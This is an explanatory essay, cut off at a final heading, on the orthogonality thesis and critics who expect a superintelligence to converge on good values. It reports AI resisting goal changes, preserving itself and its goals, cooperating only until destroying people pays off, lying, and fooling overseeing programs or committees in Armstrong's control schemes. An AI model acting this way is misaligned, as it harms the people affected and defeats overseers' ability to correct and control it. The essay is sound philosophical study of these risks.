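# Would a superintelligence come to value complexity, life or its makers? The orthogonality thesis and its critics

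## What the orthogonality thesis says and what would refute it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind's level of intelligence sets almost no limit on what that mind can want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper on artificial intelligence (AI), and writers on the risks of AI have relied on it since. Its critics expect that a mind far more intelligent than a human's would come to value complexity, spare living things, feel grateful to its makers, or arrive at a morality that humans would endorse.

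Much of the argument is about one example. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can and resists any attempt to give it another goal. In his telling, well-meaning programmers get the goal system wrong, and the machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. A common objection is that anything clever enough to do this would also see that paperclips are pointless. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against this objection in *General purpose intelligence*. When he posted a draft, he summarized the objection as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a biological version of the objection. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic"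 because they separate intelligence from values entirely, whereas evolution tied what animals learn to what they need.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, grant that such a pointless goal offends intuition, and they test that intuition with a thought experiment. A paperclip-making AI is about to take you apart for your atoms but lets you plead your case. You could point out an error in its arithmetic, but if it has made none, it is hard to think of anything you could say that would matter to it, except that sparing you will eventually yield more paperclips. A critic of the thesis has to name some other consideration, such as moral truth, and explain why it would move a better reasoner.

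### The terms of the dispute

Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2003 as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. It excludes Deep Blue, the chess computer, because it was good only at chess. It also excludes the scientific community, which can do things that no single scientist can, because the community is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

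His list of fields includes "general wisdom", which is hard to reconcile with a passion for paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) settled on a narrower sense of intelligence: skill at prediction, planning, and finding means to ends. A good doctor and a poisoner who plans well are both intelligent in this instrumental sense, whatever they are trying to do. The thesis is about this kind of intelligence. A critic who replies that real intelligence includes good judgment about ends may be right about the English word, but still has to show that a machine without such judgment would be worse at achieving its goals.

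A system's final goal is what it wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to another goal, as the paperclip machine wants steel. "Wanting" here need not imply feelings. In the published *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses an informal test, by which a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, a system that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream among its goals.

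Agents with very different final goals may still want many of the same means. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and his examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Miller and colleagues compare it to guessing what a stranger wants. You may not know what she cares about most, but she probably wants health and money, since they help with nearly everything.

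The distinction between final and instrumental goals matters in this debate because behavior that serves an instrumental goal can look like good character. A machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi might treat people well for years because cooperation gets it more digits. Bostrom warns that its conduct would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying people. A claim that superintelligences would come to care about people, forests or complexity is therefore a claim that they would value these things as final goals, not just as means to something else.

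### Four versions of the thesis

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a logically possible agent.

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, but it allows exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent system with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that an agent would need five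 planets' worth of material to write them down or twenty years to check them. To refute the thesis as Bostrom and Armstrong defend it, a critic has to show that intelligent agents could not hold a large class of goals, including making paperclips, rather than just one unusual goal.

People use the term "orthogonality thesis" for several different claims. The weakest is Bostrom's own, the possibility version, which says that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips could exist. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, stresses that one suitable design is enough to make this true. Some designs may well be hard to give certain goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that cares only about its own sensory input, would be hard to rework into one that cares about making diamonds out in the world. But some other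 design might have that goal, so to refute the possibility version, a critic must show that no design could.

The buildability version is the claim that if people can build a superintelligence at all, they could build one with almost any goal. Bostrom warns in a footnote that this might not be easy, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong argues for this version, though he says his arguments only make it more likely and do not prove it. He also names two ways it could be false. Under what he calls Incompleteness, no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Under Convergence, every such superintelligence would end up with one of a set of goals narrower than the present range of human motives. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but it would give little reason to expect a kind superintelligence,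 since the unreachable goals might be the kind ones.

Arbital calls the no-handicap version the strong form. Suppose rich aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those paid humans, with no distortion or blind spot in its thinking. Defenders of the "pointlessness" reply would refute this if they showed that a mind could go on loving paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and that this failure made it less intelligent than a mind that works for pay. Any special difficulty in keeping the goal over time would also count against the strong form.

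In the comments under the entry, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to quantify this. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximizer could think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equal technology. Christiano used a stricter standard, which required the gap in efficiency to shrink toward zero as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, though he would still have called that weaker version very likely. He also thought that most of the plausible ways the thesis could fail would be bad news. Human values seemed to him much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that a powerful mind could not hold.

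A design could pass this test and still be beyond what human engineers could build, so the no-handicap version does not imply the buildability version.

The last version, the independence version, is the claim that among the minds people will actually build, you can't infer anything about what a mind wants from how intelligent it is. The name of the thesis suggests this reading, since "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. This claim is much stronger than the others, and Bostrom's paper gives no argument for it. Taken strictly, it is almost certainly false, if only because, as he notes, very simple systems may be unable to have complicated goals. The open question is whether intelligence and goals are linked in a way that makes the most intelligent systems reliably kinder than the rest, or reliably worse.

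Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can hold in every environment, from a weak one, on which there is some environment where it can hold. (Arbital uses "strong" and "weak" differently.) They attack only the strong thesis, with cases in which rivals give an agent reason to change its own goals, and they accept that a machine with no serious rivals could keep wanting paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, likewise argues about minds that arise and compete, and does not challenge the logical possibility of such pairings. It also offers no support for the view that a superintelligence would adopt human morality, because it predicts that the goal to win out will be the growth of intelligence itself.

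### Four claims of convergence

Value convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same or similar final goals. The four main varieties discussed here differ in what the agents are supposed to converge on, and each comes in two strengths. In the "necessarily" form, every sufficiently intelligent mind will hold the value in question, whatever it wanted at the start. In the "probably" form, greater intelligence makes the value much more likely among the minds people will actually build, though some may not hold it.

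| What the superintelligence comes to value for its own sake | "Necessarily" form | "Probably" form |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Every superintelligence prizes intricate things or minds | Most that people build will prize them |
| Life | Every superintelligence wants living things to go on living | Most that people build will want this |
| Its makers | Every superintelligence is grateful to whoever built it | Most that people build will be grateful |
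| A morality humans endorse | Every superintelligence adopts such a morality | Most that people build will adopt one |
| Versions of the thesis that this form contradicts | Possibility, buildability, no-handicap and independence | Independence; also no-handicap, if other goals are rare because they make a mind less capable |

The entry for the "necessarily" form assumes that the necessity is absolute. If great intelligence brought a love of life only by a law of nature, a superintelligence without that love would still be logically possible, as a planet without gravity is. The possibility version would therefore not be refuted, but it would matter little to people worried about AI, because no engineer could build such a superintelligence.

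The "probably" form could look true for two different reasons. Intelligence might tend to bring a value with it. Or the companies that build the most intelligent systems might also work hardest to make them kind, so the most intelligent systems would be the kindest even though intelligence didn't make them so. Only the first is convergence in the critics' sense. The second is a result of good engineering, so it gives no reason to expect a carelessly built system to be kind.

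Some of the four varieties could be true and others false, and none of them would guarantee that humans are safe. A machine might value complexity but not consider humans complex enough to matter, or it might be grateful only to the engineers who wrote its code. What is possible, what is likely and what would be good for humans are separate questions, and answering one seldom settles another.

### What the possibility version leaves open

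Suppose people build a thousand superintelligences, and 999 of them turn out to be gentle, wise and fond of their makers purely because they are so intelligent. The possibility version would still be true, because the one remaining machine would prove it. Even if all thousand were gentle, a paperclip maximizer might still be possible, though nobody had built one. A critic who expects high intelligence to normally produce good values therefore does not contradict what Bostrom wrote in 2012. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes close to showing this in its own wording. It describes the thesis as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory", and then objects that the scenarios built on it are unrealistic, which could be right even if the thesis is true.

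The possibility of a paperclip maximizer does not by itself show that anyone is in danger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or that it will have any built-in aversion to power. Concluding that this would lead to catastrophe requires further premises, including that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power as a means, and that a superhuman agent that sought power would be a catastrophic risk to humanity. Even granting the first of these, the paper concludes only that before switching such a system on, people should not be *extremely* confident that it will not seek power. How likely it is to seek power depends on the goals it has.

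The independence version would not settle that either. If every builder managed to make every system kind, whatever its intelligence, you could infer nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence, and nobody would come to harm. Builders try to give their systems particular goals and have some skill at it, so the danger depends on how often they fail and what goals the systems have when they do. Some arguments for danger instead treat the goals of a future AI as a random draw from all possible goals, nearly all of which have no place for human beings.

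Arbital draws fairly modest policy conclusions: people could build a nice AI, but they could also bungle the attempt, and then the AI would not decide to be nice of its own accord. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that they will have to put in the values they want. Bostrom mostly takes the same line, saying that nobody should "blithely assume" a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom. But in one place he writes that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that cares about human welfare, which is an engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis does not support.

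## The case that high intelligence can serve any goal

### Hume on reason and desire

The defenders' case starts from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's argument that reason alone can never move anyone to act, which he made in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thought that people reason either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects, which they learn from experience. He argued that neither kind of reasoning gives a person a goal. A merchant adds up an account to find out what will pay his debt, but the total would not move him if he had no interest in paying. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another does not move someone who cares about neither.

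Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a false belief, as when someone craves a fruit he wrongly thinks delicious, or it can lead him to choose means that won't work. Without one of these mistakes, Hume held, it is not unreasonable even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". A paperclip maximizer with accurate beliefs and workable plans makes neither mistake, so its goal is not unreasonable by Hume's standard.

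He also explained why people tend to think otherwise. Calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, a wise person who becomes kinder through reflection is drawing on kindness she already had, and a machine that began with none could not become kinder in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* separates Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate from his claim that moral distinctions do not come from reason, and notes that scholars disagree about what he meant by each. The first claim supports the orthogonality thesis because it implies that even a machine that could discover moral truths by reasoning would still need some desire to act on them. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a modern version, which holds that action requires a desire and that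 reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. On this view, a machine that wanted only paperclips could come to want steel by reasoning that paperclips can be made from it, but could not reason its way to a new desire from facts alone.

### If Hume was wrong

Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on this theory, so he described several ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. In the simplest, a machine has a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs. A woman may feel some pull to give her savings to strangers and still spend the money on her children. To rule this out, a critic would have to say that moral belief outweighs every possible desire, which is a much stronger claim than saying that moral belief has some pull.

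A machine might also reach any level of intelligence without acquiring the motivating beliefs. It would need to know a great deal about morality to deal with people, but it could predict that they will call an act wrong without itself believing that the act is wrong. Arbital likewise describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about value.

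Bostrom's third suggestion is that a mind could be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs move people would not apply to such a mind. He adds the condition that engineers could set it to pursue any final goal. That condition is nearly the orthogonality thesis itself, so the suggestion gives the thesis little independent support.

He has a separate answer for critics who believe in objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. A machine might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still be excellent at prediction and planning. It would then not be fully rational, but it would be no less capable of achieving its goals.

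These replies show that the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false, but they don't show that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. To argue that it is, the thesis's defenders describe how such a machine would work.

### Changing what the machine counts

Arbital's main argument is that a machine that wants paperclips should be as good at making them as a contractor that cares only about its fee. Both have to work out how many paperclips a plan would yield and how to find a plan with a high yield. These are questions of fact, and their answers don't depend on why someone is asking. A factory's output, for example, depends on steel, electricity and machinery.

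The same short procedure describes both machines:

```
for each plan the machine can think of:
    predict what would happen
    score the prediction
carry out the plan with the highest score
```

When the outcome of a plan is uncertain, the machine averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. For a plan π with possible outcomes o, the expected score is the sum of P(o | π) × U(o). The machine's knowledge of the world goes into P, the probabilities, and what it wants goes into U, the scoring rule. Suppose it is comparing four plans, with these made-up predictions:

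| Plan | Paperclips made | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Build wire mills now | 10 million | 0 |
| Build hospitals now | 0 | 5,000 |
| Do research for ten years, then build wire mills | 40 million | 0 |
| Do research for ten years, then build hospitals | 0 | 20,000 |

If U counts paperclips, the machine picks the third plan. If a programmer rewrites U to count lives, the machine picks the fourth, though its predictions and the way it searches through plans stay the same.

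Under either rule the machine spends ten years on research, though neither rule gives any points for research. This is Arbital's answer to people who think a paperclip maximizer would fall behind for lack of curiosity. A critic who sees that curiosity would lead to more paperclips has found a better plan for making them, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would find it too.

A mind with a new scoring rule still predicts the world as well as before, whereas a mind with bad arithmetic would order the wrong amount of steel and its mills would stand idle. This difference matters because a skeptic might say that if you can edit a mind's goals and leave the rest alone, you can also edit its arithmetic and get a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that some of its looser arguments, such as the sheer number of possible minds, are open to this objection.

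One commenter under the entry found a more serious gap. He said the argument seems to be about how hard goals are to *achieve*, when the dispute is about how hard they are to *hold*. The contractor's final goal is its fee, so its success doesn't show that a mind could have paperclips as its final goal and be just as capable. Arbital's reply is that an intelligent agent would want to protect its goals. As the commenter pointed out, that gives the agent a reason to try, but it doesn't show that the agent could become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them.

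### AIXI

Armstrong's paper begins with AIXI, a formal model of general intelligence that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, though the reward may come only rarely, according to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). AIXI does not know what kind of world it is in, so it treats every world that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis and starts by giving simpler worlds exponentially more weight (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). It updates those weights as observations come in and chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects over time. It will explore when the information is likely to bring more reward later.

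Armstrong points out that you can turn any measurable goal into a reward. AIXI, which he regards as the theoretically best agent of its type, will make paperclips if it gets a point for each paperclip, and save lives if it gets a point for each life saved. He therefore concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme case.

AIXI is "best" only in the sense that it gets the highest expected reward averaged over all the worlds it considers, not in every one. The result also depends on the weights it initially gives those worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes starting weights, of the same general type, that make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI can also score almost as low as an agent can on a measure of intelligence that uses different weights from its own. These results weaken the case for treating AIXI as the ideal of intelligence, but they give no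 reason to think that it would do better with kind goals than with the goal of making paperclips.

A further problem is that AIXI maximizes reward, and it pursues paperclips only as long as they bring reward. You could argue that a version rewarded for making paperclips and a version rewarded for saving lives have the same final goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly addresses this. It extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function (roughly, one where events far enough in the future make little difference to the score) and proves that an optimal policy exists. But this agent, too, represents the world as a history of its own actions and perceptions. It could rank these histories in almost any way, which gives it far more freedom than a reward signal would, though that is still not quite the same as caring about paperclips it will never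 perceive.

AIXI is also impossible to run, because no computer could carry out the calculation, and the computable approximations need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the job of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If it could succeed, then such an AI is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal. He draws out what else they would have to believe:

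- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce such an algorithm.
- A human society with a strong motive, vast resources and a million years to work on it would fail as well.
- A rich human society that was strongly motivated to achieve G could not do so, and neither could any alien society.
- No program of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

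Armstrong finds it especially hard to reconcile the failure of a whole motivated society with what we know of human nature. This point would be stronger if the society had chosen G for itself, but in his example the motive comes from a powerful being that threatens to destroy everyone unless they cooperate.

Under that threat, people would pursue G only to survive. The society as a whole still has goal G by Armstrong's informal test, which is based only on outcomes. A critic who thinks that wanting something for its own sake involves more than outcomes can reject the test.

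### From human minds to superintelligences

Armstrong's argument about machines of roughly human ability starts from the variety of human goals. A digital copy of someone's brain would have that person's goals, and humanity has included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. People will do an even wider range of things as a means to something else. Someone threatened with a gun might fill in forms or put sharks into tanks without becoming any more or less intelligent.

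He proposes building the gunman and the victim into one program. One part measures progress toward G and punishes or erases the other part if there isn't enough. The other part has human-level intelligence and cares above all about surviving, so it works hard for G. The overseeing part can be quite stupid, as long as it can tell whether things are going well. The method therefore works only for goals that a program can measure, and only while the clever part cannot fool or disable the simple one.

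Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because people would have to create one through some process, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, that might not be able to reach every goal. But he finds it hard to believe that every such process leads to the same few goals. Builders who wanted a different goal would try to prevent this, and they would have to fail even when they knew about the danger. Pointing out that builders often miss their target doesn't help the critics, because mistakes could just as well produce a wider range of goals.

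Stuart Armstrong's best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and answers them accurately. A human-level AI with some goal G could ask the oracle what would happen if it took each of various actions, then take the one that is best for G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must say that nobody could build an oracle. That is hard to defend, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. The denier would have to claim that this ability stops working when it is used for certain goals.

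Armstrong also suggests stranger schemes, such as one in which a kind superintelligence might agree to work for G for one day in return for something it badly wanted. Its owners could switch it off at the end of the day, before giving it the reward, and start a fresh copy the next morning. They could also have a committee of human-level AIs check everything a superintelligence does, though he admits that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to fool any such committee. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that every scheme of this kind would fail, including those nobody has thought of yet.

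Armstrong (2012) put the point more briefly in a blog post, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*. He argued that if every superintelligence inevitably adopts the true morality, its makers can do nothing to stop it and therefore cannot control it. Yudkowsky commented that the critics must also think it "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by any criterion except one.

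Another commenter replied that believers in convergence would happily accept the conclusion, since they would approve of whatever the machine did. A third compared morality to correct answers, arguing that no one can change an accurate oracle's answer to a question without making it inaccurate, and that nobody finds this sinister. Both replies seem right, and Armstrong did not claim that the argument was strong. The argument is still a problem for anyone who expects both that a superintelligence will inevitably become moral and that its makers will stay in charge.

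### The exceptions

Defenders of the thesis exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. A simple example is wanting to be stupid, but Armstrong also mentions an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. His oddest case comes from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove, and becoming more intelligent would only change which statement that is. Arbital also excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

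Some goals are impossible to achieve. Armstrong notes that an agent could still want to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would then look for a contradiction in logic. Arbital's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent with this goal would fail, but so would people who were offered a fortune to do it, so its failure doesn't show whether the goal made it less intelligent.

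The other main exception is for goals too complicated for an agent to store or consult. Bostrom adds that a machine may not count as having a goal until the goal is integrated with its decision-making, which also takes processing power. This exception is no comfort to people who hope for a kind superintelligence. "Make paperclips" is a short instruction, while a full account of what is good for human beings would be very long, so if complexity ruled out one of these goals, it would probably be the second.

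### Minds that learn their goals

In the four-line procedure, U and P are separate parts, so a programmer can change U without changing P. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation, which animals lack. Neural networks may lack it too, because training shapes the whole network and doesn't necessarily produce a distinct part that holds the goal.

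Armstrong says that the thesis would be trivially true of machines with a replaceable utility function, but that neural networks, evolved programs and humans are not built that way. He therefore relies on arguments involving brain copies, gunmen and oracles. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes his paper for leaving unclear whether it claims only that highly intelligent agents with any goal could exist in theory, or something stronger.

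Wei Dai, commenting on the 2012 post, described how the stronger claim could fail. The only practical ways to build a superintelligence might be to evolve one, or to copy the smartest humans into computers and let them modify themselves. Oracles and general planners might remain too weak to compete until a superintelligence already existed. Builders would then have only a narrow range of goals to choose from, even though almost every goal would be possible in principle.

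Christiano suggested another possibility in the comments on Arbital. A powerful mind might contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the mind's overall goal. Keeping them in check would take constant effort, and a mind that simply wanted to expand its influence might save some of that effort. He considered the argument from idealized agents with unlimited computing power the only robust one for the thesis, and noted that it does not address efficiency. His worry doesn't support the hope that a superintelligence would be kind, because the minds with the advantage would be the ones that let competition shape their character.

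AIXI and the four-line procedure are therefore weak evidence about what training will produce. They do count heavily against the claim that intelligence *must* bring good values, since a single intelligent design without good values is enough to refute it. The oracle argument applies more widely to trained minds, because it requires only accurate predictions that another program can use, not a separate goal inside the mind. If a trained superintelligence refused to give those predictions, or lied, the cause could be goals it had picked up in training, so its behavior wouldn't show that intelligence had produced those goals. A critic would have a much better case if the predictions themselves became less accurate whenever they served a bad end.

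## The argument that a superintelligence would discover moral truth and act on it

A superintelligence would know many facts. If some of them are facts about right and wrong, it might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong and stop doing it. This hope depends on moral realism, the view that some moral statements are objectively true, meaning roughly that they would be true whatever anyone thought about them.

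Moral realism is not enough by itself. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go and sees that killing everyone would improve its chances. It could easily work out that the killing would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. But it could accept either fact and carry on, because neither has anything to do with winning at Go. A critic who expects moral truth to stop the machine needs a longer argument:

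1. Some moral statements are objectively true.
2. A superintelligence could find out which ones are true, and would do so.
3. Any mind that knows it morally ought to do something has some motive to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would outweigh all the others.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence would do what is right, whatever goal its builders gave it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In an earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he considered moral realism and three other challenges to the orthogonality thesis and the related thesis of instrumental convergence, and found the criticisms far from conclusive.

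### Why someone might believe it

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Given a choice between a very painful operation next Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. When the day comes, he suffers as much as anyone would, and minds it. He makes no factual mistake. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

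Parfit thought this man irrational, and most people who hear about him probably agree. But he is not unreasonable by Hume's standard, since he has no false beliefs and his plans work. If he is nonetheless irrational, then Hume missed that a desire can be faulty in itself. A desire to fill the universe with paperclips looks at least as odd as indifference to Tuesdays, so perhaps a mind that reasoned well enough would drop both.

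One blogger who defends the argument thinks that a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would have to know calculus to take over the world, and it would surely know that there can be no married bachelors. Nobody learns these things just by looking at the world, so he thinks a mind able to work them out could work out moral truths too. He isn't persuaded by the objection that people can imagine a brilliant machine that never does. They can also imagine one that reasons well about everything else but denies evolution, and nobody expects such a machine to exist.

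He gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, and he still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%. If moral truth is his only reason for doubting the thesis, these figures imply that he gives the rest of the argument about a 59% chance of being right if realism is true.

Another version of the argument draws on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and does not depend on moral facts that exist independently of reasoning. Kant held that you should act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a promise he means to break fails this test, because if everybody did the same, nobody would believe such promises and he would get no loan. Kant thought the test comes from reason itself and so binds every rational being, human or not. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who defends a modern version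 of his view, argues that a person who values anything must value her own capacity to choose, and must then value the same capacity in others. If she is right, a superintelligence that killed people for their atoms would be contradicting itself.

### Irrational but not stupid

Bostrom argues that Parfit's man need not be unintelligent, since the man could predict and plan flawlessly and still not care about Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational.

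The case is also weaker support for convergence than it first appears. Parfit's man already knows all the ordinary facts, so learning facts of that kind would not cure him. A critic has to suppose that he is missing a special kind of truth, that he has a reason to care about Tuesdays, and that he would start to care once he learned it. The example gives no evidence for that. When a reader pressed him on this, the blogger agreed that a mind could have such a preference in theory, but claimed that a very rational mind would not. "Rational" here has to mean more than skill at reaching goals, and the critic still has to show that a mind could not have that skill without this further kind of rationality.

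Kant's test runs into a similar problem. A paperclip maximizer could will that everyone maximize paperclips. The principle of lying whenever a lie brings more paperclips would fail the test, because nobody would believe the lies if everyone followed it. But this would change the machine's behavior only if one of its goals were to act on principles that everyone could follow. Korsgaard's argument starts from a person who regards her goals as worth pursuing. A machine that scores plans and carries out the best one need not judge whether its scoring rule is worth following. A Kantian may answer that such a machine does not act for reasons, but that would not stop it from making paperclips.

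### Whether there are moral truths to find

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective moral facts would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect them. Some realists answer that numbers are just as strange. Others say that moral facts are ordinary facts about what is good for people, which science could in principle study. If so, it is easy to see how a machine could learn them, but also how it could learn them and not care, like the Go machine with the Ten Commandments.

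If there are no objective moral truths, greater intelligence would make a machine less likely to believe in them. Häggström compares this belief to the belief that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent mind is less likely to hold because it is false.

People who reject moral realism can still hold firm moral views. Häggström is highly skeptical of realism but says that he discusses ethics almost daily. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. But Blackburn does not think this wrongness is an independent fact that a machine could discover, so his certainty gives no reason to expect a machine to share it.

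The blogger tries to make the argument safer with a wager. He argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people may as well act as though it were true. He gives the wager a 50% chance of being sound, calculates a 7.5% chance that realism and the wager both fail, and concludes that realism is 92.5% likely. This is a mistake, because a wager can give people a reason to act as if a claim were true without making the claim more likely. If realism is false, a machine would have no moral truths to find, even if the wager is sound.

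Even if there are moral truths, a superintelligence might miss them. One participant in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's ideas, was inclined to accept a version of the argument but found it hard to rebut Bostrom's suggestion that great intelligence might not lead to true moral beliefs.

The comparison with mathematics does not remove the difficulty. False mathematical beliefs tend to lead to contradictions or to practical failures such as collapsed bridges, so any mind with goals has a reason to correct them. A false moral belief may have neither effect. One of the blogger's readers compared the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centers, each a consistent and defensible view of the world. In this comparison, reasoning moves a mind from wherever it starts toward greater consistency, but nothing marks out the center where the moral truth lies,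 and from most starting points a mind would never reach it. The blogger replied that reasoning can give people a grasp of deep new truths as well as tidy up what they already believe. If he is right, a superintelligence probably would find the moral truth, but he gave no way to check whether an apparent insight of this kind is real.

### Whether moral knowledge motivates

Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. Suppose a man says he ought to visit his sick mother, but feels no pull to go and no discomfort at staying home. His friends may doubt that he meant what he said. Externalists, who reject internalism, think he could have meant it and not cared.

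The argument requires the version of internalism in which a moral judgement brings a motive to act. If the judgement brings only a reason, a machine could have that reason and ignore it.

The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well but is unmoved by it. Imagine a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but would feel no reluctance to rob them. Dung (2024) points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. Instead, they deny that she sincerely judges robbery to be wrong. Some say that she uses "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean what other people call wrong. Others say that she lacks real competence with the word.

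Dung concludes that internalism is about when something counts as a moral judgement, and that we can't use it to predict how anyone will behave. He imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Even the strongest internalism allows for this machine. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, is not comforting.

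A critic could answer that the machine must be missing some knowledge, and that a superintelligence would know whatever humans know. But the machine might be able to say what a wise person would think of any act and explain why. According to Dung, amoralists can't make genuine moral judgements because they lack the required motive, and that lack has nothing to do with intelligence.

I think the critic's real difficulty is with the word "know".

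The argument works only if "knowing" a moral truth means the same thing throughout. Premise 2 is in doubt if knowing that killing is wrong includes being moved not to kill, because intelligence may not be enough to bring that knowledge. If knowing only means having the right answer, a mind could know that killing is wrong and still not be moved, which puts premise 3 in doubt.

A superintelligence might discover moral truth through experience. Someone who has burned her hand knows something about pain that a textbook could not have taught her, and part of that knowledge seems to be that pain is bad. The blogger suggests that an AI would try to become conscious to find out what experience could teach it, much as people would try an unfamiliar experience if many aliens assured them that it was good. But people would try it because they already want good experiences. A machine that wanted only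 paperclips would need to expect that becoming conscious would lead to more paperclips, and it would have a reason to refuse if it thought the experience might change its goals.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that a moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. There is little reason to expect a superintelligence to be psychologically normal. If being practically rational means being good at reaching its goals, a superintelligence may well qualify, but it is then unclear why moral judgements would have to motivate it. If it means responding properly to moral reasons, then calling a superintelligence practically rational assumes what the critic's argument was supposed to prove.

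### Whether the moral motive would win

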